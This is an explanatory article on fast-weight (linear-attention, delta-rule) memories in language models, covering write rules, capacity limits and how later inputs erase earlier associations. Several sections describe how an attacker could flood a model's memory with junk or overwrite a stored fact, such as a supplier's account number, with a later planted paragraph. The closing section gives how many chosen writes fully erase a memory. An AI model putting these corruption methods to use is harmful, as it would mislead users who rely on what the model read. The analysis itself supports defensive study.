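# How much fast-weight memories can hold, and how new inputs overwrite what they stored

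## What is a memory that a model writes while it reads?

Training sets the weights of a neural network, and in most networks they then stay fixed. Fast weights instead change with the input while the network runs, so they can serve as a short-term memory of what the network has read. Several current large language models use fast weights in most of their layers.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design, the transformer, stores something for every token it has read, so both its memory and the computing needed to search it grow with the text. A fast-weight layer instead keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, which every new token alters. This saves a good deal of computing, but a later passage can damage what the layer stored from an earlier one, either by accident or because somebody wrote the later passage to do so.

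### Storing and reading an association

For each token, the layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) by multiplying the token's internal representation by matrices learned in training. The *value* is the content to store, the *key* is the address where it is stored in the memory, and the *query* is the address the layer uses to look something up. A stored key and its value are together called an association.

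The simplest fast-weight memory is a matrix, S. It stores an association between a key k and a value v as the outer product vkᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. To read the memory, the layer multiplies S by a query q. If S holds a single association, the result is v(kᵀq), the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. If k and q have length one, kᵀq is the cosine of the angle between them. For two keys of length one, this cosine is their *overlap*, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they point the same way.

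Take the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value v₁ = (1, 2). Their outer product has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Multiplying it by k₁ gives back (1, 2). Now add a second association, k₂ = (0, 1) with v₂ = (3, 1). Its outer product has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1), and the sum of the two tables is

S = [1 3; 2 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The query (1, 0) still returns (1, 2), and the query (0, 1) returns (3, 1). Both associations sit in the same four numbers and neither disturbs the other, because the keys are orthogonal.

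A query between the two keys returns a mixture of their values. For q = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, the memory returns 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ = (3, 2), which was never stored. If (0.6, 0.8) were the key of a third association, reading with it would return the third value plus this mixture. An error in reading one association that is caused by others in the same memory is called *interference*. Only two directions can be mutually orthogonal when keys have two numbers, and only d when keys have d numbers.

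### Attention without the softmax

The attention layer of a transformer uses keys, values and queries too, but keeps every key and every value separately. For a query q it computes the score kⱼᵀq for each stored key. It passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one and strongly favours the highest scores, and it returns the weighted average of the values. Without the softmax, the output is

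y = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀq) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Sq.

The middle step only moves the brackets, but this changes what the layer has to store. The left-hand form needs all past keys and values, while the right-hand form needs one matrix, to which each token adds its own vkᵀ. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) used this identity in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* to show that this kind of attention, called linear attention, is a fast-weight memory.

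The identity is exact, but it does not apply to the ordinary transformer, which uses a softmax. Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced the linear transformer in 2020. It stays closer to the ordinary transformer by passing keys and queries through a function φ, replacing the exponential inside the softmax with φ(k)ᵀφ(q), and dividing the output by the sum of the scores. The same regrouping works with φ(k) in place of k. From here on, k means the key after any such function has been applied. Later models mostly dropped the division, and Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, report that it proved unnecessary in practice.

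Irie and Gershman also point out that a transformer without its softmax gains nothing from having a store that grows with the text, because a fixed-size matrix gives identical outputs. The softmax is what lets a transformer pick one item sharply out of a large set, and a matrix memory lacks that ability.

### Three rules for writing

The update in the identity above is the *additive rule*, which never removes anything. Two other rules matter for what follows. In all three, the expression to the right of the arrow becomes the new memory.

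- Additive rule: S ← S + vkᵀ
- Delta rule: S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ
- Gated delta rule: S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The delta rule first reads the memory with the key k, which returns Sk. It subtracts this from the new value v to get the *residual*, v − Sk. The layer then writes only the residual, scaled by the *write strength* β, which it computes for each token. If the key has length one, reading with k after the write returns (1 − β)Sk + βv, so β is the fraction of the residual that one write removes. At β = 1 the new value completely replaces the old one, and at β = 0 nothing changes.

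A write replaces a fraction β of the old value only because the key has length one; for other keys, the fraction is β times the squared length. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, the usual name for a layer that uses the delta rule. The layer therefore scales every key and query to unit length before using the memory. It computes β with a sigmoid, whose output is strictly between 0 and 1, so a single write always leaves some of the old value, though possibly very little.

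The gated delta rule first shrinks the whole memory by a factor α, the *forget gate*, and then applies the delta rule to what remains. The layer also computes α from the current token.

The three rules come apart when a model writes the same key twice with different values. Start from the memory above and write the new value (5, 4) under k₁, which so far held (1, 2):

| Rule | Read under k₁ | Read under k₂ |
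|---|---|---|
| Before the write | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Additive | (6, 6) | (3, 1) |
| Delta, β = 1 | (5, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Delta, β = 0.5 | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Gated delta, α = 0.8, β = 1 | (5, 4) | (2.4, 0.8) |
| Gated delta, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 | (2.9, 2.8) | (2.4, 0.8) |

The additive rule returns the sum of the old and new values. Writing v₁ under k₁ a second time makes the memory return twice v₁, whereas under the delta rule the residual is zero and the second write changes nothing. At full strength, the delta rule replaces the old value with the new one and leaves the association under k₂ unchanged. With the forget gate, the value under k₂ shrinks by a fifth, even though the write went to an orthogonal key.

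The update rule determines what a memory can forget. Under the additive rule, old associations stay in the state until later ones accumulate on top of them, according to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026). The delta rule can correct one association at a time but cannot clear many stale ones at once, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026). The forget gate can clear many at once, but less selectively. A variant called Kimi Delta Attention reduces this tradeoff by giving each coordinate of the key its own forgetting factor.

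The delta-rule write is also exactly one step of gradient descent, with learning rate β, on the memory's error at the current key, ½‖Sk − v‖². The layer is therefore training a very small model, the matrix S, on each association as it arrives. Models in the style of Titans replace the matrix with a small neural network, called a *neural memory*, and update its weights by gradient steps during reading. The simple algebra above no longer describes this kind of memory.

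### Where the idea came from

Widrow and Hoff published the error-correcting delta rule in 1960, and Steinbuch described memories built from outer products in 1961. Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory already worked like the example above, writing by summing outer products and reading by multiplication. The designer supplied the patterns to be associated. As Schlag and colleagues stress, these early systems did not learn what to store or under which key.

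During the 1980s several researchers objected that networks with frozen weights were too rigid. Von der Malsburg (1981) multiplied slow weights by fast ones, and Hinton and Plaut (1987) added the two. Irie and Gershman point out that neither proposal had a mechanism for learning how the fast weights should change; Hinton and Plaut trained both sets with the same algorithm at two different speeds. Schmidhuber added such a mechanism in papers from 1991 to 1993. In his design, a slow network learns by gradient descent to produce pairs of vectors, whose outer products change the weights of a second, fast network. The slow network in effect programs the fast one, which is why the design was later called a "fast weight programmer".

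The transformer appeared in 2017, from a different line of work. Ba and colleagues had connected one type of fast-weight network to attention a year earlier, but the connection began to matter in practice only with the linear transformers of 2020. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber spelled it out and argued from it that linear transformers must run into a storage limit on long sequences. They proposed the delta rule as a remedy, reasoning that a full memory needs a way to select what it keeps. Yang and colleagues then added the forget gate, producing the layer now known as Gated DeltaNet.

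### The models that use it

Large models have since adopted Gated DeltaNet and its relatives, nearly always alongside ordinary attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network, three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet and the fourth is an attention layer. Each layer runs several memories side by side, called heads. SemiAnalysis, citing the model card, gives a head dimension of 128, and Qwen's card for the older Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B lists the same number. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid uses somewhat shorter keys. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 30 heads with values of length 2d = 192, where d is the key length, so each key has length 96.

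Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest example. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reads the technical report to mean that each head in these layers holds one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. The successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, kept all 69 of these layers and changed the other 24, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026).

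The mixture may improve benchmark scores as well as efficiency. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model, first on 400 billion tokens of short context and then on 80 billion of longer context. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for the version with full attention throughout, and scored higher on eight of them. The team cautions that the comparison does not show which component caused each gain. It keeps attention in the remaining layers because it thinks no memory of finite size can exactly reproduce direct retrieval of single tokens. Those layers also matter for any attack, because the model may still use attention to find something its matrix memories have lost.

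### Flooding and targeted overwriting

A 128 by 128 matrix memory has 16,384 entries, whether the model has read a hundred tokens or a million. An attention layer instead appends each new key and value, so later text can compete with an old entry but cannot alter it. A matrix memory has no separate slots, so every write changes numbers that other associations also use. The model writes all text into the same matrices, whoever wrote it, including the user's instructions and any web page it is summarising.

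An attacker could try to corrupt this kind of memory in two ways. *Flooding* degrades the whole memory by making it store many useless associations. *Targeted overwriting* replaces the value of one stored association by writing under the same key or a similar one.

Flooding occurs even in the two-dimensional example, where the memory holds (1, 2) under k₁ and (3, 1) under k₂. Suppose the delta rule, at full strength, writes a junk value, (1, 4), under the key (0.6, 0.8). A read under the new key then returns (1, 4), but a read under k₁ returns (−0.2, 3.2) and one under k₂ returns (1.4, 2.6). The junk write has corrupted both older associations, even though its key matches neither of theirs. The delta rule ensures only that the newest association reads back correctly. Keys with more dimensions give the memory more room before this happens, but that room is still finite.

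The second write in the table is a targeted overwrite, in which (5, 4) replaced (1, 2) and left k₂ undisturbed. The Qwen Team describe this behaviour as the point of the design, since repeated or similar keys update an existing association and outer products do not accumulate without limit. The formula treats a correction and an attack the same way. If a document gives one account number for a supplier and a later paragraph gives another, a good memory should store the later one, so an attacker only needs to write the later paragraph.

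In both examples the attacker picked the vectors directly, but a real attacker picks words, which the trained weights turn into keys, values, write strengths and forget gates. In the Qwen layers, each key also depends on a few neighbouring tokens through a short convolution. From the second layer upwards, the representation used to compute the key can also carry information from all the preceding text. The same supplier's name can therefore produce different keys in different sentences. To replace one value, an attacker has to find wording whose key is close to the old one in enough heads and layers to change the answer. Flooding requires less precision, because the junk only has to spread over the directions that the stored keys occupy.

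## How many associations can a matrix memory hold?

The number of associations a matrix memory can hold depends on its size, how precise its output must be, and the rule used to write to it. A 128-by-128 matrix can return at most 128 arbitrary values exactly. The same matrix can hold more than a thousand associations if its output only has to match the right value better than any other value on a known list. Writing associations by adding up outer products uses the matrix less efficiently than fitting it to all of them together.

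### Exact recall

Suppose a memory S has to hold N associations. Write the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, with d rows and N columns, and the values as the columns of a matrix V. The memory recalls every value exactly if

SK = V.

This equation has a solution for every choice of values only if K has rank N. That means the N keys are linearly independent, so no key is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with d rows has rank at most d, so a matrix memory can hold at most d arbitrary values exactly, one for each of d linearly independent keys.

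The two-dimensional example in the previous section goes beyond that point. Its third key, (0.6, 0.8), is a weighted sum of the first two, so every matrix that holds the two original values returns (3, 2) for it. A third association can be stored under that key without changing the first two only if its value is (3, 2). The junk write stored (1, 4) there, so the older values had to change.

The limit is the same however the model computed S, because it follows from reading the memory by multiplying S by a query. It applies to the additive rule, the delta rule and the gated delta rule, and would also apply to a procedure that went over every association a thousand times. Counting equations gives the same limit. Each row of S has d adjustable numbers and must satisfy N equations, one per association. Longer values don't raise the limit, because each row they add to S comes with N more equations.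 Longer keys do raise it, because they add adjustable numbers to each row, and this is how polynomial features of the key enlarge a memory.

For up to d linearly independent keys, there is always a matrix that recalls every value exactly. One such matrix is S = V(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ, since SK = V. The keys don't have to be orthogonal, although the additive rule recalls arbitrary values exactly only when they are. Schlag and colleagues derived their storage limit from this orthogonality condition and concluded that a linear transformer may be over capacity once the text is longer than d tokens. The rank argument gives the same limit but applies to every write rule.

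The limit for arbitrary values is on the number of independent keys, not the number of writes, so writing one key a hundred times uses only one direction. If the values are a linear function of the keys, there is no limit, since a single matrix can return 2k for every key k. Each matrix has its own limit, which is 128 for one head in Kimi K3 and 96 for one head in Olmo Hybrid, but each model runs many heads in many layers.

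### Noisy recall under the additive rule

Most uses of a memory can tolerate some error. Under the additive rule, with keys of length one, reading with the key kᵢ returns

Skᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼvⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other associations and cᵢⱼ is the overlap between kᵢ and kⱼ. The first term is the stored value and the sum is interference.

For random keys, the expected size of this interference depends on the dimension d. On any set of d orthogonal axes, the squares of the coordinates of kⱼ add up to one, because kⱼ has length one. If kⱼ is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d. When the first axis points along kᵢ, the square of the first coordinate is cᵢⱼ², so squared overlaps average 1/d. For d = 128, a typical overlap is about 0.09.

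Suppose the values all have the same length and point in independent random directions. The products between different values then cancel on average, leaving only the squared terms. The squared length of the interference, called its energy, averages (N − 1)/d times the energy of one stored value. For more than a few associations, this is close to N/d.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, obtain the same ratio for Gaussian keys and values. They conclude that linear attention can recall associations reliably only if the key dimension is at least roughly equal to the number of associations.

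The ratio also gives the cosine of the angle between the output and the stored value, which is roughly 1/√(1 + N/d). This cosine declines steadily as N grows, with no sudden drop at N = d. With d = 128, an additive memory can hold about 14 associations before the cosine falls below 0.95. With 128 associations, the noise is as strong as the value and the cosine is about 0.71, even though a better-chosen matrix could still recall all 128 exactly. With 1,280, the cosine is about 0.3.

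Zhong and colleagues apply the same measure to softmax attention. With the usual scaling of the scores, they approximate the noise energy as N/exp(2√d − 2). For d = 128, the divisor is about 900 million instead of 128. The calculation assumes random keys, so the exact figure means little for real text, but it indicates why the attention layers in a hybrid model can pick out one old token among many thousands.

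### Choosing the right value from a list

A noisy output may still identify the right value if the possible values are known in advance. In top-1 recall, each candidate value vⱼ receives the score vⱼᵀSkᵢ, and recall succeeds if the value stored under kᵢ scores highest. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate how many associations can all pass this test at once. Their candidates are the n stored values. They draw all keys and values independently from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction, scaled so that a typical vector has length close to one.

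Noise matters less here because it spreads over d directions, while a candidate's score depends only on the component along that candidate. In an additive memory, the total noise energy is about n/d, but the variance of a single competing score is about n/d². With d = 128 and 1,000 associations, the noise has nearly eight times the energy of the stored value, but a typical competing score is only about 0.25 from zero, while the correct score is around 1.

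With so many competitors, however, one of them is likely to score unusually high. The largest of n independent draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. The strongest competitor therefore scores about (√n/d)√(2 log n). Setting this equal to the correct score of 1 gives

d² = 2n log n.

This estimate treats the scores as independent, which they are not, but Barnfield and colleagues prove that it still gives the right threshold. As n and d grow, the probability that some matrix ranks the correct value first for every key approaches one if d²/(n log n) stays above 2, and zero if it stays below 2.

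So at the threshold, the matrix needs 2 log n entries per association. Identifying one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits, so each entry stores roughly 0.72 bits of information about which value belongs to which key.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix exists above the threshold by correcting the errors of additive storage. They first sum outer products on nearly all of the coordinates, which ranks the correct value first for most keys. For each key that failed or only narrowly succeeded, they then add another outer product on a small block of reserved coordinates, weighted by how far that key fell short.

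The proof of impossibility uses the differences between scores. Correct recall requires the score of vᵢ minus the score of vⱼ to be positive for every key kᵢ and every competitor vⱼ. Each difference is a linear function of S, with coefficients given by the matrix (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ. The team show that, below the threshold, some of these matrices can be multiplied by positive weights so that they add up to zero. The same weighted sum of the score differences is then zero for any S, so the differences cannot all be positive.

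Additive storage without repairs needs d²/(n log n) to exceed 8, four times the best possible value. Barnfield and colleagues prove that any ratio above 8 is enough and state that the constant cannot be improved for this rule. The correct scores also vary, with about the same spread as the competing ones. When the ratio is 8, the lowest of the n correct scores and its strongest competitor are both about one half.

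### The same threshold from statistical physics

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same threshold by a different method. They write it as the reciprocal of the form above, p log p/d² = 1/2, where p is the number of associations. A simple count explains the logarithm. For a given key, a random matrix ranks the correct value first with probability 1/p. If the results for the p keys were independent, it would rank the correct value first for all of them with probability (1/p)ᵖ = exp(−p log p). Only the matrix's d² adjustable numbers can offset this small probability, so p log p can grow only in proportion to d².

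All keys share one list of candidates, so the tests are not independent. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore studied a decoupled version of the problem, in which each key has its own list. They calculated its threshold with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that often gives correct answers but does not prove them. In simulations, the original and decoupled versions failed at indistinguishable loads.

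The two teams independently conjectured the value before either could prove it. Barnfield and colleagues later proved it for the original problem, and Giorlandino and colleagues then adapted that proof's approach to the decoupled problem. Both teams used AI tools to develop their proofs, but the earlier physics calculation was done without them.

The physics calculation also explains how the best matrix outperforms additive storage. Below capacity, its correct scores cluster just above the highest competing score. An additive memory scatters them widely, so many are higher than necessary and a few are too low. Giorlandino and colleagues found this pattern when they trained matrices with d = 150 at several loads. The competing scores kept the same bell shape throughout, so training had worked by raising the correct scores rather than suppressing the others.

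Reducing a matrix's rank lowers its capacity less than proportionally. The threshold for p log p/d² is 0.50 for a full-rank matrix, 0.46 at half the rank and 0.31 at a quarter. Giorlandino and colleagues prove these values for the decoupled problem. For the original problem, they prove that a matrix can reach these values, but not that they are the maximum.

### Ranking near the top

Later layers of a network may be able to use a value that a middle layer ranks high but not first. For this case, Barnfield and colleagues define a listwise criterion, which requires the correct value to outscore the average of its k strongest competitors, where k is a fixed fraction r of the list. A score above that average also beats the weakest of the k, so the correct value ranks among the first k.

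The logarithm now disappears, and capacity becomes a fixed multiple of d²:

n = d²/[(1 + a²)H(a) + a·h(a)].

Here h is the density of a standard normal variable, H is its cumulative distribution, and a is the average of the top fraction r of that variable. Below this load, a fitted matrix meets the criterion for all but a vanishing share of the keys. The multiple of d² is 0.25 for a place in the top 10% of the list and 0.12 for a place in the top 1%.

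This is a weak form of recall when the list is long, since the top 10% of 4,000 candidates still contains 400 values. Additive storage can also rank most correct values fairly high at such loads. With d = 128 and 4,000 associations, the correct value scores about two standard deviations above the average competitor. By Barnfield and colleagues' estimate for additive storage, the median correct value then outscores about 98% of the list, although some can rank near the middle.

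For d = 128, the results compare as follows.

| What counts as recall | Matrix | Associations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.95 with the stored value, on average | Additive | about 14 |
| The exact value, for every key | Best possible | 128 |
| Correct value ranked first, for every key | Additive | about 350 |
| Correct value ranked first, for every key | Best possible | about 1,160 |
| Correct value in the top 1%, for nearly every key | Best possible | about 2,000 |
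| Correct value in the top 10%, for nearly every key | Best possible | about 4,000 |

The last four figures are leading-order values: they come from formulas that become accurate only as n and d grow without bound. At d = 128 the error can be large. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a more accurate threshold for the best possible matrix is

d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n).

For d = 128, this correction raises the top-1 figure from about 1,160 to about 1,830. It comes from a simplified model that treats all the scores as unrelated, and nobody has proved it for the real problem, but it fits the simulations well. Across matrices of seven sizes, Barnfield and colleagues estimated the coefficient of the log log n term at −2.97, against a predicted −3. Giorlandino and colleagues also found that matrices with d between 50 and 500 stored more than the limiting formula predicts. The true top-1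 capacity at d = 128 is therefore probably well above 1,160, but 1,830 is only an approximation.

### What the top-1 results assume

The best-possible figures are for a matrix chosen using all the pairs at once. Barnfield and colleagues check every association before choosing which ones to strengthen with their repair method, and Giorlandino and colleagues trained each matrix with up to several hundred passes over the full set. A language model instead writes each association once, in order, and a delta-rule layer can damage older associations when it writes new ones. No write rule can exceed the best-possible threshold for random keys and values, and an actual layer may fall far below it.

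The additive figure of 350 carries over better, because a sum of outer products is the same in any order. A layer that uses the additive rule ends up with exactly the matrix the theorem describes if it has no forget gate and its keys and values behave like random ones.

The fixed list of candidates is a larger departure from practice. In the theorem, the list contains only the n stored values. A memory layer inside a language model has no such list. It passes its output to later layers, which combine it with the outputs of other heads. The model does choose from a list at the end, its vocabulary, but that list is much longer, and more candidates make it more likely that a wrong one scores highest. With 100,000 candidates instead of n, the estimate above becomes n = d²/(2 log 100,000), or about 710 for d = 128. The theorem does not cover this case, but the estimate indicates how much capacity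 depends on the list.

The results also assume that the query equals the stored key. If a later passage refers to the same thing in different words, the query may differ from the key, which lowers the correct score and leaves the competing scores about the same.

### Keys that are not random

Text does not produce random keys, because related words and repeated phrases tend to give similar ones. For additive storage with keys of length one and random values, the interference formula gives the noise energy in reading kᵢ as the sum of the squared overlaps between kᵢ and all the other keys. This sum is about N/d for random keys and grows as the keys become more similar.

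Other arrangements of keys can be much worse. Keys that occupy only 32 of 128 dimensions make the noise four times as strong. If all keys share a component that makes any two overlap by 0.3, each stored association adds 0.09 to the noise energy instead of 1/128, more than eleven times as much. Even the best arrangements offer little improvement once the memory is crowded, because the average noise energy is at least N/d − 1 for any set of keys, a limit known as the Welch bound.

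Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, tested a related formula on real data. Their memory also adds up outer products, but each key first passes through R random features. The inner products of these features approximate a chosen measure of similarity between keys. The noise energy is then about

(N − 1)/R + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ²,

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between keys i and j. More features reduce the first term. The second depends only on the keys and the similarity measure, so it remains however large the memory becomes.

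Zhang and colleagues predicted recall by putting the measured similarities into the formula, without fitting anything to the recall results. Across 72 test conditions with image data, the predicted cosine between output and stored value was off by 0.004 on average. Without the similarity term, the average error was 0.29.

In one experiment, the keys were 4,096 image descriptions from the vision network ResNet50, each with 2,048 numbers. The descriptions were so alike that they effectively used only six or seven directions. Even with unlimited features, the average cosine could not exceed 0.65. Subtracting the average description from each key raised this limit to 0.98. Reducing the keys to 256 numbers each and equalising the spread in every direction raised it to 0.996, so the shorter keys allowed better recall.

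Near-duplicates had a similar effect in medical scans. Zhang and colleagues compared 120 scan slices from 120 patients with 120 slices from 24 patients, five neighbouring slices from each. The upper limit on recall was lower for the neighbouring slices in all eight combinations of body part, scan type and image encoder.

Similar keys do less harm if their values are similar too, because the values that leak into the output then point in roughly the right direction. When Zhang and colleagues used real, correlated values, the formula based on keys alone was off by 0.11 on average, while a version that also included the similarities between values was off by 0.004. These experiments measured the angle of the output, and an output that points in roughly the right direction may still not separate the correct value from a close neighbour. The keys also came from images, so the results show how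 similarity affects an additive memory but not how similar a language model's keys are.

A matrix chosen using all the pairs at once can compensate for some kinds of unevenness in the keys. Giorlandino and colleagues show that if the keys are Gaussian but spread more widely in some directions than in others, the best possible threshold stays the same, as long as the keys still span every dimension. The matrix can undo the stretching, which the additive rule cannot do.

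Even a fitted matrix is sensitive to errors in the query when two keys are nearly identical. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) have an overlap of 0.96. If the number 0 is stored under the first and 1 under the second, an additive memory returns 0.96 for the first key, almost the value that belongs to the second. The only matrix that recalls both numbers exactly has the single row (0, 3.57). It separates the keys by multiplying the second coordinate by 3.57, which also magnifies any error in that coordinate. An error of 0.05 there changes the output by about 0.18.

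## How quickly do later writes erase earlier ones?

Each delta-rule write removes a little of what the memory already held. If the keys are random and d is 128, about 89 full-strength writes remove half of an old association. An attacker who could choose the keys freely would need 128 writes to erase a full memory completely. A strong forget gate has nearly the same effect in fewer tokens, regardless of their keys.

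### What a write removes

The delta rule can be rearranged to separate what it removes from what it adds:

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The factor I − βkkᵀ acts on the query before it reaches the old memory. It multiplies the query's component along k by 1 − β and leaves every component orthogonal to k as it was. After m later writes, the old memory S₀ therefore contributes

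S₀(I − βk₁k₁ᵀ)(I − βk₂k₂ᵀ)…(I − βkₘkₘᵀ)k₀

to a reading under an old key k₀. The later values do not appear in this product. How much of the old memory survives depends only on the later keys and write strengths, while the later values determine what error replaces it.

### A stream of random keys

The results in this part come from the update rules, not from a published paper. They assume that each later key has length one and an independent random direction, and that β stays constant.

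Squared overlaps between random keys average 1/d, so the average of kkᵀ is I/d. One write then multiplies the old association by 1 − β/d on average. Because the keys are independent, the factors multiply:

average surviving share = (1 − β/d)ᵐ.

With d = 128 and β = 1, each write removes on average about 0.8% of what remains of an earlier association. The average share left falls below one half after 89 writes, to 37% after 128 and below 1% after 588. The share varies a little between associations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 after 89 writes. At β = 0.5, removing the first half takes 178 writes. Associations fade faster when keys are shorter. With the 96-number keys of Olmo Hybrid, half is gone after 67 writes at β = 1.

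Each later write also adds noise to the reading. Suppose the later values are as long as the old one and point in independent random directions. A write then adds β²/d to the noise energy on average, measured in units of one stored value's energy. Later writes erase this junk just as they erase everything else, multiplying its energy by 1 − β(2 − β)/d each time. Summing over m writes gives

noise energy = [β/(2 − β)] × [1 − (1 − β(2 − β)/d)ᵐ].

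At β = 1, the noise levels off at the energy of one stored value. At β = 0.5, it levels off at a third of that. Noise in a delta-rule memory therefore stays bounded, however long the text. *ATMA* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. The state of its gated delta-rule memory stayed flat as the text grew longer, while that of an ungated additive memory did not. However, the model's forget gate also limits growth, so the test does not isolate the effect of the delta rule.

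If the memory was full before the junk arrived, the reading also includes parts of the other old associations. In a memory that holds 128 values of length one under orthogonal keys, with β = 1, the average squared length of a reading stays at 1 throughout the stream, while the part that comes from the right value shrinks. The cosine between the reading and the old value therefore roughly equals the share of that value that survives.

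The additive rule, by contrast, keeps the old signal at full strength, but the noise energy grows without limit as m/d. After 128 junk writes, the cosine is 0.71 under the additive rule and 0.37 under the delta rule. After 1,280, the additive rule's cosine is 0.30, while the delta rule retains less than a ten-thousandth of the old association.

The table shows how many junk writes each kind of memory can take before an old association reaches each of three stages of decay. It assumes d = 128, random keys and a memory that held 128 associations without error before the junk writes began. The last column is a rough estimate based on comparing a typical correct score with the highest of 1,000 competing scores.

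| Rule | Half the signal gone | Noise as strong as signal | Old value no longer beats 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | never | 128 | about 1,190 |
| Delta, β = 1 | 89 | 44 | about 150 |
| Gated delta, α = 0.95, β = 1 | 12 | 21 | about 40 |

The additive rule preserves an old association better than the delta rule does when later writes are random and irrelevant. The delta rule works better when keys recur and when the model has to recall something recent, because its newest association always reads back well. Under the additive rule, the newest association reads back with as much noise as the oldest.

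DeltaNet retains an association indefinitely only if its key is orthogonal to every later key, so the statement in *FG²-GDN* (2026) that DeltaNet "retains all past associations indefinitely" is not true in general. In a random stream, the loss is exponential even without a forget gate. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports a related pattern in trained delta-rule models, which favour recent items in recall tests.

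### Writing more weakly

A lower write strength β slows the erasure, but it also stores each new association more weakly. In a long random stream, a new value enters the memory at strength β, against background noise with energy β/(2 − β). By the estimate used for the last column of the table, an association stays recoverable from a list of 1,000 for about 150 writes at β = 1, 260 at β = 0.5, and a maximum of about 450 near β = 0.13. Below about β = 0.05, a single write is too weak for even the newest association to stand out from the noise.

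Some trained layers write more weakly than that. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, examined test-time-training (TTT) layers, which also update their memory by gradient steps as they process input. In two language models whose TTT memory is a matrix, Hu multiplied the learning rate by the squared length of the key. This product equals β in the plain delta rule. Each layer's median was between about 0.001 and 0.04. At β = 0.04 and d = 128, the plain rule would take more than 2,200 random writes to lose half of an old association.

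This does not predict how the models themselves behave, because their layers normalise the memory's output before computing the error and compute the updates for 16 tokens at a time from the same starting weights. Hu therefore warns against converting the measured strengths into a speed of revision. Weak writes can still build a strong association through repetition. In the plain rule, r writes of the same value under the same key store a share 1 − (1 − β)ʳ of it, which at β = 0.04 passes one half after 17 writes.

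### Memories that overwrite their past

Physicists found the same trade-off in the 1980s in a network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982. It consists of N units, each either on or off. Like the additive rule, it stores patterns by summing outer products, but each pattern serves as both key and value. To recall a pattern, the units start near it and repeatedly update one another until they stop changing. This works for up to about 0.138N random patterns. Beyond that point the network can't recall any of them, a state known as total confusion.

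In *A memory which forgets*, Parisi (1986) prevented the collapse by capping the strength of each connection. New patterns then gradually push out old ones, and in Parisi's simulations the most recent 0.04N patterns remained retrievable. Nadal, Toulouse, Changeux and Dehaene proposed related schemes the same year. Such memories became known as palimpsests, after manuscripts whose old text was scraped off to make room for new. Brunel and Nadal (1997) point out in *Modeling Memory* that these models reproduce a basic feature of human working memory, in which new items displace old ones.

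Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, mathematically analysed one of these schemes, in which a pattern's weight falls exponentially with the number of patterns learned since, the same form as the surviving share above. They also found the same dependence on write strength. If new patterns enter too weakly, the network retrieves none of them. Above a critical strength, its capacity rises to a maximum and then falls. Simulations near the best strength gave a capacity of about 0.059N, less than half of Hopfield's 0.138N.

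The network loses that capacity in exchange for always being able to learn. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) describes this loss as common to all the early palimpsest models. Mézard and colleagues showed that repetition can partly avoid it. The network never loses a pattern that it relearns often enough, and endlessly repeating a whole sequence at very low strength brings the capacity back up to that of the Hopfield model.

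*Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) works out Parisi's model at all temperatures, where temperature stands for randomness in the units' updates. An old pattern becomes irretrievable because its signal fades, while the noise is the same for patterns of every age. Patterns are lost for the same reason under the delta rule in a long random stream. In both cases, a moderate setting of the rule keeps patterns retrievable longest.

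The comparison with Hopfield networks is limited because their sudden collapse comes from the units updating one another. A matrix memory returns its output in a single multiplication, so an additive one gets steadily worse as it fills. An overloaded palimpsest memory loses old patterns but can still store new ones. Overloading an additive memory or a Hopfield network harms both the recall of old patterns and the storage of new ones.

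### A stream of chosen keys

An attacker who could choose the junk keys could erase the old memory faster by making them mutually orthogonal, because random keys partly erase the same directions. With orthogonal keys and β = 1, each write erases one direction completely and leaves the others alone. After d such writes, the product of the erasing factors is zero, so nothing of the old memory remains. For d = 128, this takes 128 writes, whereas random keys need 588 to bring the average surviving share below 1%.

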